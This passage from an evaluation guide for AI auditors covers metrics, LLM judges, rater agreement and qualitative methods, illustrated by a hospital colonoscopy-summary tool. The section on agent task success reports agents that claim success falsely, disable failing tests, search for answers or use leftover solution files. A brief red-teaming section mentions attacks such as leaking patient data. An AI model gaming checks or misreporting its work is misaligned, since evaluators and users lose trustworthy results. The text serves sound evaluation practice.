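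Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC measures only ranking and so can't be faulted for leaving out the consequences of errors. In their view, AUPRC ignores the negatives that a system correctly leaves alone, changes with the rate of positives and has no clear interpretation. Practice hasn't settled on one metric. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to evidence for heart devices that use AI, still lists AUPRC beside AUROC and calls for calibration measures with either. An auditor worried about the burden of false alarms can avoid this dispute by reporting the number of false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use, which shows the extra work for specialists more directly than an area under a curve.

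A ranking can be good overall but still fail staff who only have time to check the top of the list. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond Surrogates* that a model's AUROC can rise because it orders low-ranked items better, even while its top results get worse. For example, if two of ten summaries are faulty, a checker that ranks them first and tenth has an AUROC of 0.5, while one that ranks them third and fourth has an AUROC of 0.75. But a specialist who reads only the top two summaries would find a faulty one using the first checker and none using the second.

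This situation usually arises with search tools, and metrics that give more weight to the top of the list suit it better. One such metric is mean reciprocal rank, the average over all questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. The testers of an investment research tool used it in the Singapore pilot. If the first relevant document ranks first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.58.

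### Calibration and the Brier score

If ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUROC would stay at 0.91, because the order of the patients would be the same. But a woman almost certain to have cancer would get an estimate below 1%, and a doctor following the model would advise against advanced surgery. The change would destroy the model's calibration. Among cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a 5% probability, about 5% turn out positive.

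Evaluators can check calibration in increasing detail. The ratio of observed to expected events shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. For ADNEX it was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration slope shows whether the estimates are too extreme (below 1) or too close to the average (above 1). ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so the spread of its estimates was about right. A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with observed rates across the range of predictions. Some metrics summarize the plot in a single number, such as expected calibration error, which sorts cases into groups and averages the gap between prediction and outcome. Van Calster and colleagues treat the plot as the main tool because expected calibration error depends on how the evaluator forms the groups and doesn't show whether the model over- or underestimates.

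The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but the value is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common faults are. If 1% of the 10,000 summaries are faulty, a checker that assigns each one a 1% probability of being faulty scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of zero, without telling any two summaries apart. If half are faulty, assigning each one a 50% probability scores 0.25. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the checker's score to the score from assigning every summary the average fault rate. A scaled score of zero means the checker predicts no better than the average rate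 does.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that on average only the true probabilities achieve the best score. Accuracy at a 10% threshold isn't proper. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's low estimates with a simple statistical adjustment, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1, a common average of precision and recall, got markedly worse. The corrected model put more women above the 10% line, which caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. That is better overall if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but accuracy counts both errors equally, so an auditor who relied on it would have rated the model lower even though its probabilities had improved.

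### Recent guidance on medical prediction models

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), published in its final form in *The Lancet Digital Health* that December, assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure had to be proper, and it had either to be purely statistical or to account correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 failed both. The recommended core set is AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. Evaluators may also report recall and precision descriptively.

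Others put more weight on the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found that papers at three major machine-learning venues mostly used a fixed threshold or looked only at the top-ranked cases. They argue for metrics that cover many thresholds, because errors may have different consequences for different users of a forecast. The Brier score does this, since it is equivalent to averaging the loss from errors over every threshold from 0 to 1. Critics object that many of those thresholds are absurd in a clinic. Flores and colleagues answer with a clipped version that covers only a plausible range, such as 5% to 40% for ADNEX, and they show how it relates to decision curves. The two camps therefore disagree less than it seems, since both reject accuracy at an arbitrary threshold and want clinicians to supply the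 range. However, Van Calster and colleagues prefer separate measures of ranking and calibration because those show a developer what to fix.

More recent work uses much the same tools. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (November 2026) uses the Brier score, several calibration measures and net benefit as examples. It reports net benefit as the gain over treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better.

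| Question | Metric | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all cases does the system get right? | Accuracy | The cost of each kind of error |
| What share of positive cases does it catch? | Recall | False alarms |
| What share of its flags are right? | Precision | Missed cases |
| Do positive cases rank above negative ones? | AUROC | Costs, and whether the probabilities are right |
| How precise are the flags as recall rises? | AUPRC | Negatives correctly left alone |
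| Do the probabilities match what happens? | Calibration plot | Whether the system separates cases well |
| How close are the probabilities to the outcomes overall? | Brier score | Whether ranking or calibration is at fault |
| Does using the system lead to better decisions? | Net benefit or expected cost | Harms outside the chosen costs |

### Results by subgroup

An average can hide poor performance on one group, so auditors should calculate the main metrics separately for each demographic group or type of case that matters. Suppose 30 of the 100 faulty summaries concern patients with complicated histories, and checker B catches 22 of them, against 58 of the other 70. Recall is 73% in the first group and 83% in the second. But with only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 56% to 86%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Van Calster and colleagues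 mention an older rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. An auditor who wants to compare groups needs about that many in each group, which often means collecting extra cases from the smaller groups.

Groups can also differ in calibration. Risk estimates may be right on average but too low for one group and too high for another, and a separate calibration plot for each group will show this. Van Calster and colleagues plotted calibration for the ADNEX model separately by menopausal status, and they recommend the same method for checking fairness to minority groups.

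Auditors need to decide in advance which metric should be equal across groups, because an imperfect system usually can't make all of them equal. For example, with the same recall and false alarm rate, checker B's calculated precision was 13.9% where 1% of summaries were faulty and 64% where 10% were. If two groups of patients differed in this way, a checker could have the same recall and false alarm rate for both but very different precision. Equal recall is the natural requirement where a missed error does the most harm.

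### Two ways to misapply a sound metric

A metric can suit the problem in general and still give misleading results on a particular data set. One example from Maier-Hein and colleagues is the use of the Dice overlap score on very small structures in medical imaging.

A one-pixel error lowers the Dice score much more for a small structure than for a large one. Suppose software marks a square of the right size, but one pixel too far to the right. If the square is 100 pixels wide, 9,900 of its 10,000 pixels overlap with the reference, and the Dice score is 0.99. If it is two pixels wide, two of its four pixels overlap, and the score is 0.5. Two specialists outlining the structure by hand could easily differ by a pixel, so the low score may be due as much to imprecision in the reference as to an error by the software. For tiny structures, it makes more sense to count how many the software found,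 or to measure how far its marks are from the right place.

The other example is averaging that ignores how the data are grouped. In a set of 100 images from ten patients, one patient might contribute 91 images and the others one each. If the software scores 0.9 on every image from the first patient and 0.5 on the rest, the average over images is (91 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 100 ≈ 0.86, while the average over patients is (0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.54. If the audit is about how well the software serves patients, 0.54 is the relevant figure. Images from one patient also tend to resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats all 100 images as independent will be too narrow. The same applies to data from several hospitals, and to colonoscopy reports when some patients have had many examinations.

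### Comparing generated text with a reference

A summary has no single right answer, which makes it harder to score than a yes-or-no prediction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes metrics that compare the output with a reference answer from metrics that need none. The simplest comparison is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference. This works well for short facts, such as the number of polyps, if the scorer first converts everything to the same format. Otherwise "12 mm" and "1.2 cm" count as different.

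For longer text, evaluators often use word overlap. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that the output shares with the reference. Its weakness is easy to see if a specialist has written "Two polyps removed; repeat colonoscopy in three years", and two applications produce these invented summaries:

| Summary | Words of the reference that it contains | Medically correct? |
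|---|---|---|
| "Two polyps removed; repeat colonoscopy in ten years." | 7 of 8 | No |
| "The patient had 2 polyps taken out and should return for another examination in 36 months." | 2 of 8 | Yes |

The dangerous summary scores far higher than the correct one, because a single wrong word costs as much as a harmless rewording.

Semantic similarity handles rewording better. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, that represents its meaning, and the evaluator measures the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$:

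$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Semantic similarity is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing. A summary that says "ten years" can therefore score well against one that says "three years", even though a doctor would care about the error. The metric is better suited to checking whether an application behaves consistently, which is how Standard Chartered used it in the Singapore pilot. However, an application that made the same mistake every time would still get a perfect score.

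When a text's usability depends on a few facts, an auditor can avoid these problems by extracting those facts and comparing them one by one, as testers in the pilot did for money-laundering reports.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

Faithfulness metrics compare the output with its source, so they don't need a reference answer. The evaluator splits the output into separate claims and labels each as supported by the source, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Faithfulness can then mean either the share of claims that the source supports or the share that it doesn't contradict. Suppose a set of summaries contains 200 claims, of which 160 are supported, 10 are contradicted and 30 are not mentioned. A developer could truthfully publish a faithfulness score of 80% under the first definition or 95% under the second.

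For a medical summary, the stricter meaning is usually right, because a doctor will assume everything in it comes from the report. Avoiding contradictions may be enough for a chatbot that is supposed to add general knowledge. It is safest to report unsupported and contradicted claims separately, as Standard Chartered's testers did.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) is developing tools that check whether cited sources support an AI system's claims. These "measurement probes" isolate each claim and use a language model with a strict rubric to compare it with the cited source.

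Neither version penalizes omissions. A summary with one true sentence is fully faithful, even if it leaves out the largest polyp. The auditor therefore needs a second metric, such as the share of key facts in the report that appear in the summary. Faithfulness also can't reveal mistakes in the source.

### Scorers in the Singapore pilot

The AI Verify Foundation counted the kinds of scorer that testers used for the pilot's 17 applications. Testers used LLM judges most often, for 14 applications, because they are versatile and easy to obtain. They used human reviewers for 13, both to score small custom tests and to check the automated scores. They used fixed rules for ten, mainly where a language model extracted data, and smaller specialised models for four. Statistical measures such as BLEU were less popular. On average, testers used more than two kinds of scorer per application, so most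 didn't depend on a single method.

These figures show what experienced testers found practical in 2025, but not which scorers were right, because the pilot didn't compare them on the same outputs. The foundation advises people to review results more carefully the more a scoring method relies on probability.

### LLM judges and their biases

An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts with the output, a rubric and often the source or a reference answer, to get a label or a score. It can handle rewording and apply criteria that would be very hard to write as rules, but it can also make systematic errors.

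Carro and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, describe two biases. The first is self-preference, where a model tends to score its own output too highly, so the judge should ideally come from a different model family than the system under test. The colonoscopy application runs on a version of Claude, so another Claude model would be a poor judge of it. The second is position bias, where the order of two outputs affects which one the judge picks. A judge may also score a longer answer higher when the extra length adds nothing, so length is worth checking too. These biases vary in size by model and task, so an auditor has to measure them for the judge in use.

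The main safeguard is to compare the judge's scores with human judgements. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) tells evaluators to validate automated scores this way on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and calculating how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose specialists reject 20 of 200 summaries and accept the rest. A judge rejects ten of those 20 and accepts everything else. It agrees with the specialists on 190 of 200 summaries, or 95%, yet it lets through half of the bad ones. A judge that accepted everything would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

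$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the specialists had decided independently, each at their own acceptance rate. For the judge in the example, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.64. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. Kappa still treats the two kinds of error alike, so the auditor should also report recall on the summaries that specialists rejected, which is 50%. With enough human labels, an auditor can also statistically correct the overall result for the judge's errors.

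LLM judges can be unreliable as well as biased. The network notes that a model's output may vary between runs even when the evaluator has turned off deliberate randomness, for example because of how the provider groups requests. Rules don't have this problem. Under the guidance, evaluators should weigh rules against LLM judges, considering how complex the outputs are. For checking whether a recommended interval is three years, a rule is cheaper and more dependable.

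The guidance also warns that automating an evaluation can lead evaluators to measure properties that machines score easily instead of the one they wanted to measure. For example, a hospital might measure whether summaries are fluent and complete because an automated judge can assess this well, when what matters is whether a doctor would make the right decision after reading one.

### Pairwise preference

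A person or an LLM judge can compare two outputs and pick the better one, instead of rating one output at a time. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, collects such votes. People often find it easier to choose between two texts than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7, and the share of comparisons a system wins is easy to understand.

Evaluators can deal with position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries from an old and a new version of the application. The new version wins 62 times when its summary comes first and 46 times when it comes second. Its average win rate is 54%, but an evaluator who always put the new version first would have reported 62%.

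Preferences help a hospital choose between two products or decide whether an update is an improvement. They are much less useful for an audit against a criterion, because the preferred product may still be unsafe. People may also prefer a confident, well-written summary to an accurate one, particularly if they don't have the source in front of them.

### Task success for agents

The usual metric for an AI agent is the share of tasks it completes. A program can often check completion by inspecting the result. If the task was to book an appointment, for example, the program should look for it in the calendar, since the agent may report success without having booked it. The program should also check that the agent hasn't changed anything it was supposed to leave alone.

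Agents sometimes pass the check without doing the task. The network's guidance mentions models that searched for the answers online, disabled failing software tests or found solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and scanning the records of each run for signs of cheating. A success rate deserves little trust if the evaluator has read none of those records.

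The rule for combining several attempts also changes what the metric means. Imagine an agent that succeeds at a certain task 60% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others:

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts | 60% | The user makes one attempt |
| At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | 93.6% | Someone can check the attempts and keep a good one |
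| At least two of three succeed | 64.8% | The system acts on a majority vote |

The 93.6% figure fairly describes performance for a programmer who can test three candidate solutions, but it would be badly misleading for an agent that books appointments, because the agent's failed attempts affect real people. Users who need an agent to succeed every time need a different metric, based on repeated runs.

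### Guidance on running automated tests

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring method. The draft covers defining objectives, selecting and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

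Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The document still appears to be a draft, because the network linked to the draft in July and the news page of NIST's AI centre listed no final version in early December. An auditor can use it as a checklist but shouldn't cite it as a finished standard.

The network's own guidance builds on the draft and is written for outside evaluators. It covers how to use existing tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. It recommends that evaluators match the summary statistic to the objective, using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. It also recommends that they keep the scoring criteria and the scorer the same for every system they compare, even if they adapt the prompts to each system. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings are advised to do so on separate test items from the ones they use for the final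 score, so that the adjustments don't inflate it.

### Metrics for the colonoscopy application

Existing metrics can meet most of the measurement requirements for the hospital's application, as the following selection shows.

| What the audit must find out | Metric | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| How often each key fact is wrong | Exact match for each fact, and the share of reports with all eight facts right | Rules, using specialists' readings |
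| How often the recommended interval is wrong | Separate rates of intervals that are too long and too short, and their weighted cost | Rules, using specialists' recommendations |
| Whether the recommendation follows from the extracted facts | Agreement with the coded guidelines | Rules |
| Whether the summary contains unsupported medical advice | Share of summaries with at least one piece of advice that the guidelines don't support | LLM judge from another model family, checked by specialists |
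| Whether an automated score can replace manual review | Recall and false alarms for summaries that specialists reject | Specialists |
| Whether accuracy holds for unusual reports | The metrics above, separately for each type of report | As above |

Most of the scorers are rules, because the most important outputs are short facts and a recommendation from a limited set. Only the free text needs an LLM judge. The hospital would also need more than the roughly 100 reports in the pilot. If 5% of summaries had a serious error, 100 reports would produce about five such summaries, far too few to estimate the recall of an automated score.

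The table does not show how often doctors notice and correct a wrong summary. The auditor could count corrections, but the application's outputs contain no record of what a doctor read, believed or ignored.

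## Choosing and using qualitative measures

An auditor could find out how often doctors notice a wrong summary by watching them use the colonoscopy application and then asking what they relied on. Observation, interviews and structured expert review usually take more time than automated metrics, but they can provide information that a score can't.

### When a judgement or description works better than a number

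Auditors can only count the kinds of failure they have already thought of, so an audit of a new system often has to start with open-ended testing and conversations.

A description also works better when the harm depends on meaning or context. "It's fine to stay home today" is good advice for someone with flu but could make things worse for someone whose anxiety keeps them indoors, so whoever judges the reply has to know which person asked.

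Some serious failures are too rare to measure well. Suppose 2 of 1,000 summaries leave out a cancer diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, which is too wide to be much use. If the auditor reads the two cases closely, they may find that both diagnoses were added late to the laboratory reports, and that the application ignores late additions. The hospital would then know why the failure happened and what to fix.

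### Exploratory adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. If the aim is to discover unknown harms, Bogen recommends a broad group of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways. Specialists with fixed definitions and a protocol may do better at testing known safeguards. For example, security experts might get the colonoscopy application to leak patient data, but a nurse is more likely to notice that it misreads a local abbreviation.

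Local and technical knowledge both helped in the Singapore pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, one testing firm built its attacks on a chatbot around Malaysia's religious, racial and cultural context. Another firm refined its attacks on an AI agent using its knowledge of how the agent passed work from one step to the next.

Testers should record the input, the output, the version of the system, why they consider the output harmful and whether repeating the input produces it again. This gives the auditor a collection of failures, but no estimate of how common they are, because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures. Thirty failures in 100 attempts could mean that the system is fragile or that the testers are skilled. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the auditor reports who did the testing, for how long and what they tried.

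### Interviews and observation

Interviews can reveal what people expect from a system and why they trust it. They are less reliable as evidence of what people do. A doctor may believe that she checks every summary, but check only one in five when the clinic is busy. An observer could catch this, although people may be more careful when someone is watching.

*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests user studies, which look at how practitioners use a tool, and shadowing studies, in which practitioners see the tool's outputs but don't act on them. Shadowing protects patients, but it can't fully show whether practitioners would rely too much on the tool, because their decisions don't depend on it yet.

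To study reliance safely, the hospital could plant errors in summaries of old reports and ask doctors to review the summaries at their normal pace. The auditor would count the errors the doctors corrected, then interview them about the ones they missed. A link to the original report beside each fact might help doctors who never opened it, but the hospital would need another solution for those who opened it and still missed the error. The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where users ignore or overrule the application's output once it is live. Those cases are a good starting point for interviews, though they leave out the errors that users accepted.

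Patients are harder to reach than staff. Bogen recommends paying participants, providing interpreters and childcare where needed, and telling people what changed because of their input.

### How AstraZeneca's auditors used metrics

In late 2021 an outside firm audited the drug company AstraZeneca against the ethical principles for data and AI that the company had published a year earlier. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The auditors questioned staff and read documents to examine the company's procedures and selected projects, but they didn't test the outputs of any AI system.

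The audit's metrics were meant to capture whether teams followed good development practices and had suitable safeguards. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, rather than using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In one meeting, a participant said they had tried and failed to get the data behind a particular system from an external partner. A checklist might have recorded only that the company couldn't describe the data.

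Mökander and Floridi found it most fruitful when the company's experts and the auditors discussed different ways to measure a model's properties, which made them question their assumptions about fairness and transparency. They conclude that metrics in this kind of work serve mainly to prompt ethical deliberation, inform design choices and make a system's built-in values visible, rather than to decide whether the system is ethical.

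That conclusion is plausible for contested values such as fairness, but the case doesn't show that metrics are a poor basis for other verdicts. It covers only one company, which funded Mökander's doctoral research, and the audit included no technical tests. A hospital that has to decide whether an application misreads polyp sizes too often still needs an error rate and a threshold. The qualitative approach was also labor-intensive, as the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

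### Coding errors into categories

Coding means assigning each error or comment to a defined category. The auditor reads a sample of outputs, drafts categories with definitions and examples, and has two people code the same outputs independently. They compare results and revise the definitions before coding the rest.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses three categories that would also suit colonoscopy reports:

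| Category | Definition | Invented colonoscopy example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out a relevant fact that is in the record | The largest polyp is missing |
| Unsupported assertion | The summary includes a fact that isn't in the record | The summary rules out bleeding, which the report doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | The record and the summary conflict on the same fact | The polyp is 12 mm in the report and 8 mm in the summary |

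The categories have to fit the purpose of the text. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* deals with documents that explain specialists' cancer recommendations to patients. These patients need explanations that the source doesn't contain, but many coding schemes treat any addition to the source as an error. The study therefore uses its own scheme, with four types of error (factual, omission, noise and language) and three levels of severity, and also records whether each error's context is internal or external.

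Coding can also show reviewers where to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found that inaccuracies, hallucinations (invented content) and omissions may occur in different parts of a summary, a pattern that an overall quality score would not have shown.

Auditors often count qualitative codes after assigning them, so the unit of analysis matters. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries will contain at least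 one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Auditors should check what each study counted before comparing such rates.

### Building a rubric and training the raters

A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of each possible rating. It helps experts judge qualities, such as usefulness, that are hard to reduce to individual errors. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how to develop and validate one, PDSQI-9, which doctors use to rate AI summaries of clinical notes.

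A panel of nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, drafted the criteria. They started from an existing rubric for notes written by doctors, dropped two criteria that others already covered, and added one on stigmatizing language and one on citations to the original notes. They then defined each criterion and wrote instructions for scoring it, usually on a five-point scale.

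Three senior physicians from different specialties piloted the draft, and the panel revised it until all three agreed on the definitions and instructions. To train the raters, senior physicians scored three example cases and discussed them with the raters in a live session. The raters then practised, raised disagreements and scored three more cases on their own. The team began the final rating only after checking that the raters agreed well enough, and each rater did it independently.

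Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of summaries drawn from a set of 200. The junior physicians typically needed 11 minutes per evaluation, so the evaluations probably took about 140 hours in total. The researchers had instructed language models to make some of the summaries bad, for instance by inventing facts, and the rubric clearly separated the worst from the best. This was a fairly easy test, because summaries from a working product are likely to differ much less in quality.

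An auditor can often adapt an existing rubric. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* adapted an older rubric for doctors' notes by dropping two criteria that didn't apply and adding a question on hallucination, defined as information that a rater couldn't verify in the recording. It also tested the rubric on three calls to look for ambiguities. It also helps to test a rubric with raters who didn't write it, because they have only the written instructions to go on. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* condensed 43 criteria into 12 and had five outside physicians try them on 20 summaries.

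For the colonoscopy application, one criterion might be whether a doctor could safely choose the follow-up interval from the summary alone. "Safe" would mean that every finding that affects the interval is present and correct. "Needs correction" would mean that something is missing or unclear, but a doctor would notice and look it up. "Unsafe" would mean that a doctor could choose the wrong interval without any warning. These descriptions are easier to apply consistently than a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Once specialists agree on them, an LLM judge might be able to rate more summaries, with specialists checking a sample.

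### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 outputs is harmful:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 1: safe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 outputs, or 90%. Since each rater calls only 10% of outputs harmful, the agreement expected by chance is already high:

$$p_e = 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.82$$

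Cohen's kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The raters achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. They agreed mostly on safe outputs, and on only five of the 15 outputs that at least one of them called harmful. This estimate of agreement beyond chance is also imprecise because it is based on 100 outputs, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.12 to 0.77.

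Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. If the raters had agreed on 45 harmful and 45 safe outputs and still disagreed on ten, five each way, agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Other coefficients correct for chance differently. Gwet's AC1, for example, gives 0.88 for the original table. An auditor should therefore choose the coefficient before seeing the ratings, and publish the table so readers can see where the raters disagreed.

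Coefficients for larger groups of raters need similar care. The PDSQI-9 study reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 for the same ratings. The ICC compares real differences between summaries with the variation due to raters, and this version measures the reliability of an average over several raters. Alpha measures agreement between individual ratings. If $R_k$ is the reliability of an average over $k$ raters, the reliability of a single rater is

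$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.867}{5 - 4 \times 0.867} \approx 0.57$$

for the study's five main raters, which is close to the alpha. A hospital that plans to have one doctor review each summary should expect a reliability of about 0.57 rather than 0.867.

### When disagreement is an error and when it isn't

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misread the text or the instructions. They can usually settle these disagreements by discussion if there is a fact to check. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters looked for hallucinations in 1,876 AI responses. Their kappa was 0.906, and they resolved all 81 disputed cases by discussion.

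Discussion may not help when raters have different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They had 90 minutes of joint training and a detailed rubric, but their single-rater ICCs ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on ADHD.

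Agreement was lowest on whether the AI communicated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, including 96% of the responses that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the two disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted the AI to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

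Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies that more training wouldn't reconcile. The interviews support this, but the rubric probably made the disagreement worse. It described a 2 as having no disclaimer and straying into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the AI's role and recommending that the user seek care. A response that recommended a doctor without saying it came from an AI fitted neither description. Two separate questions might have helped the psychiatrists agree on what each response contained, leaving only the dispute over whether a disclaimer is necessary.

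Differences can also follow raters' backgrounds. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. They excluded careless raters from the main analysis, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results. They also simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 items on bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many bias problems that the diverse raters reported.

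These differences are real but modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the gaps are probably smaller for ordinary images.

Even raters who give the same score may mean different things by it. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found that groups used the scale differently in these ratings. East Asian and Latinx raters' higher scores tracked severity, as defined in the trained raters' guidelines, less closely than other groups' did. But these raters distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. Mishra and colleagues point out that numerical methods can't explain such differences, and recommend adding qualitative research.

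To tell whether raters disagree because of error or because they apply different standards, an auditor can have them score some outputs again later, without seeing their first answers. Raters who contradict themselves are unreliable. If each rater is consistent but the raters disagree with one another, the auditor should ask for their reasons. Two specialists who disagree about whether a report gives a polyp's size as 8 or 12 mm can settle it by checking the report. If they disagree about whether a summary should mention tiny, harmless polyps, the hospital has to choose a standard and record who chose it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start rating, so that readers can see which approach led to which ratings.

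### The objection that qualitative evidence is subjective

Critics argue that qualitative findings depend too much on who collects them and are hard to compare across audits. Bogen notes that without standard methods, it is harder to judge whether an exploration was adequate or to defend its conclusions.

Qualitative measures involve judgement, but an auditor can specify the procedure and let others check it. The audit plan can state how the auditor will choose participants, what to ask them and how coders will define each category. A second person can code a sample independently. The auditor can keep a record that links each conclusion to the interviews or outputs that support it, and report any cases that don't fit the conclusions. Quantitative metrics also involve judgement, though this is easy to overlook when the result is a single percentage.

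This is a better answer to the objection that qualitative measures are arbitrary than to the objection that their results are hard to compare. Two hospitals can compare ratings only if they use the same rubric, train their raters similarly and rate similar cases. Interviews at different hospitals may never be comparable as error rates are. Raters who agree can also be wrong, since people with the same training can miss the same problems. That is a good reason to combine judgements from experts and users, as NIST has done.

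### When turning ratings into numbers loses the finding

Averaging across criteria can hide a serious failure. A summary that scores 5 on eight criteria and 1 on accuracy averages 4.6, although it may be dangerous. An accuracy gate, a minimum score required regardless of the average, would reject it. Averaging across raters can also mislead. If two psychiatrists disagree about whether the AI needs a disclaimer, and one gives its response 4 and the other 2, the average of 3 hides their disagreement and represents neither view.

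Counting interview answers doesn't reliably show how common a behavior is. If three of eight doctors admit that they don't open the original report, the auditor shouldn't conclude that 37.5% of doctors behave this way, because eight volunteers aren't a representative sample. The useful finding may be one doctor's explanation that the report opens in a separate system and takes a minute to load. The hospital can act on that explanation without knowing how many doctors the problem affects.

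## Checking whether the existing metrics are enough

Once an auditor has candidate metrics and qualitative measures, they need to find out what these miss. They first make a coverage table that lists each measurement requirement beside the best metric available for it. They then test the metrics that seem to fit, because a metric can match a requirement in name and still measure something else.

### Building a coverage table

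The auditor marks a requirement as covered if a metric matches its property, unit, cases and standard of comparison. The requirement is partly covered if the metric captures only part of the property or falls short on one of the other three, and uncovered if no available metric measures the property at all.

For the colonoscopy application, the table might look like this:

| What the audit must find out | Best available metric | Coverage | What is missing |
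|---|---|---|---|
| How often each key fact is wrong | Exact match with specialists' readings | Covered | Nothing known |
| How often the recommended interval is too long or too short | Separate error rates and their weighted cost | Covered | Nothing known |
| Whether the recommendation follows from the extracted facts | Agreement with the coded guidelines | Partly covered | Rules for some unusual cases |
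| Whether the summary contains unsupported advice | Share of summaries that an LLM judge flags | Partly covered | A comparison of this judge with specialists |
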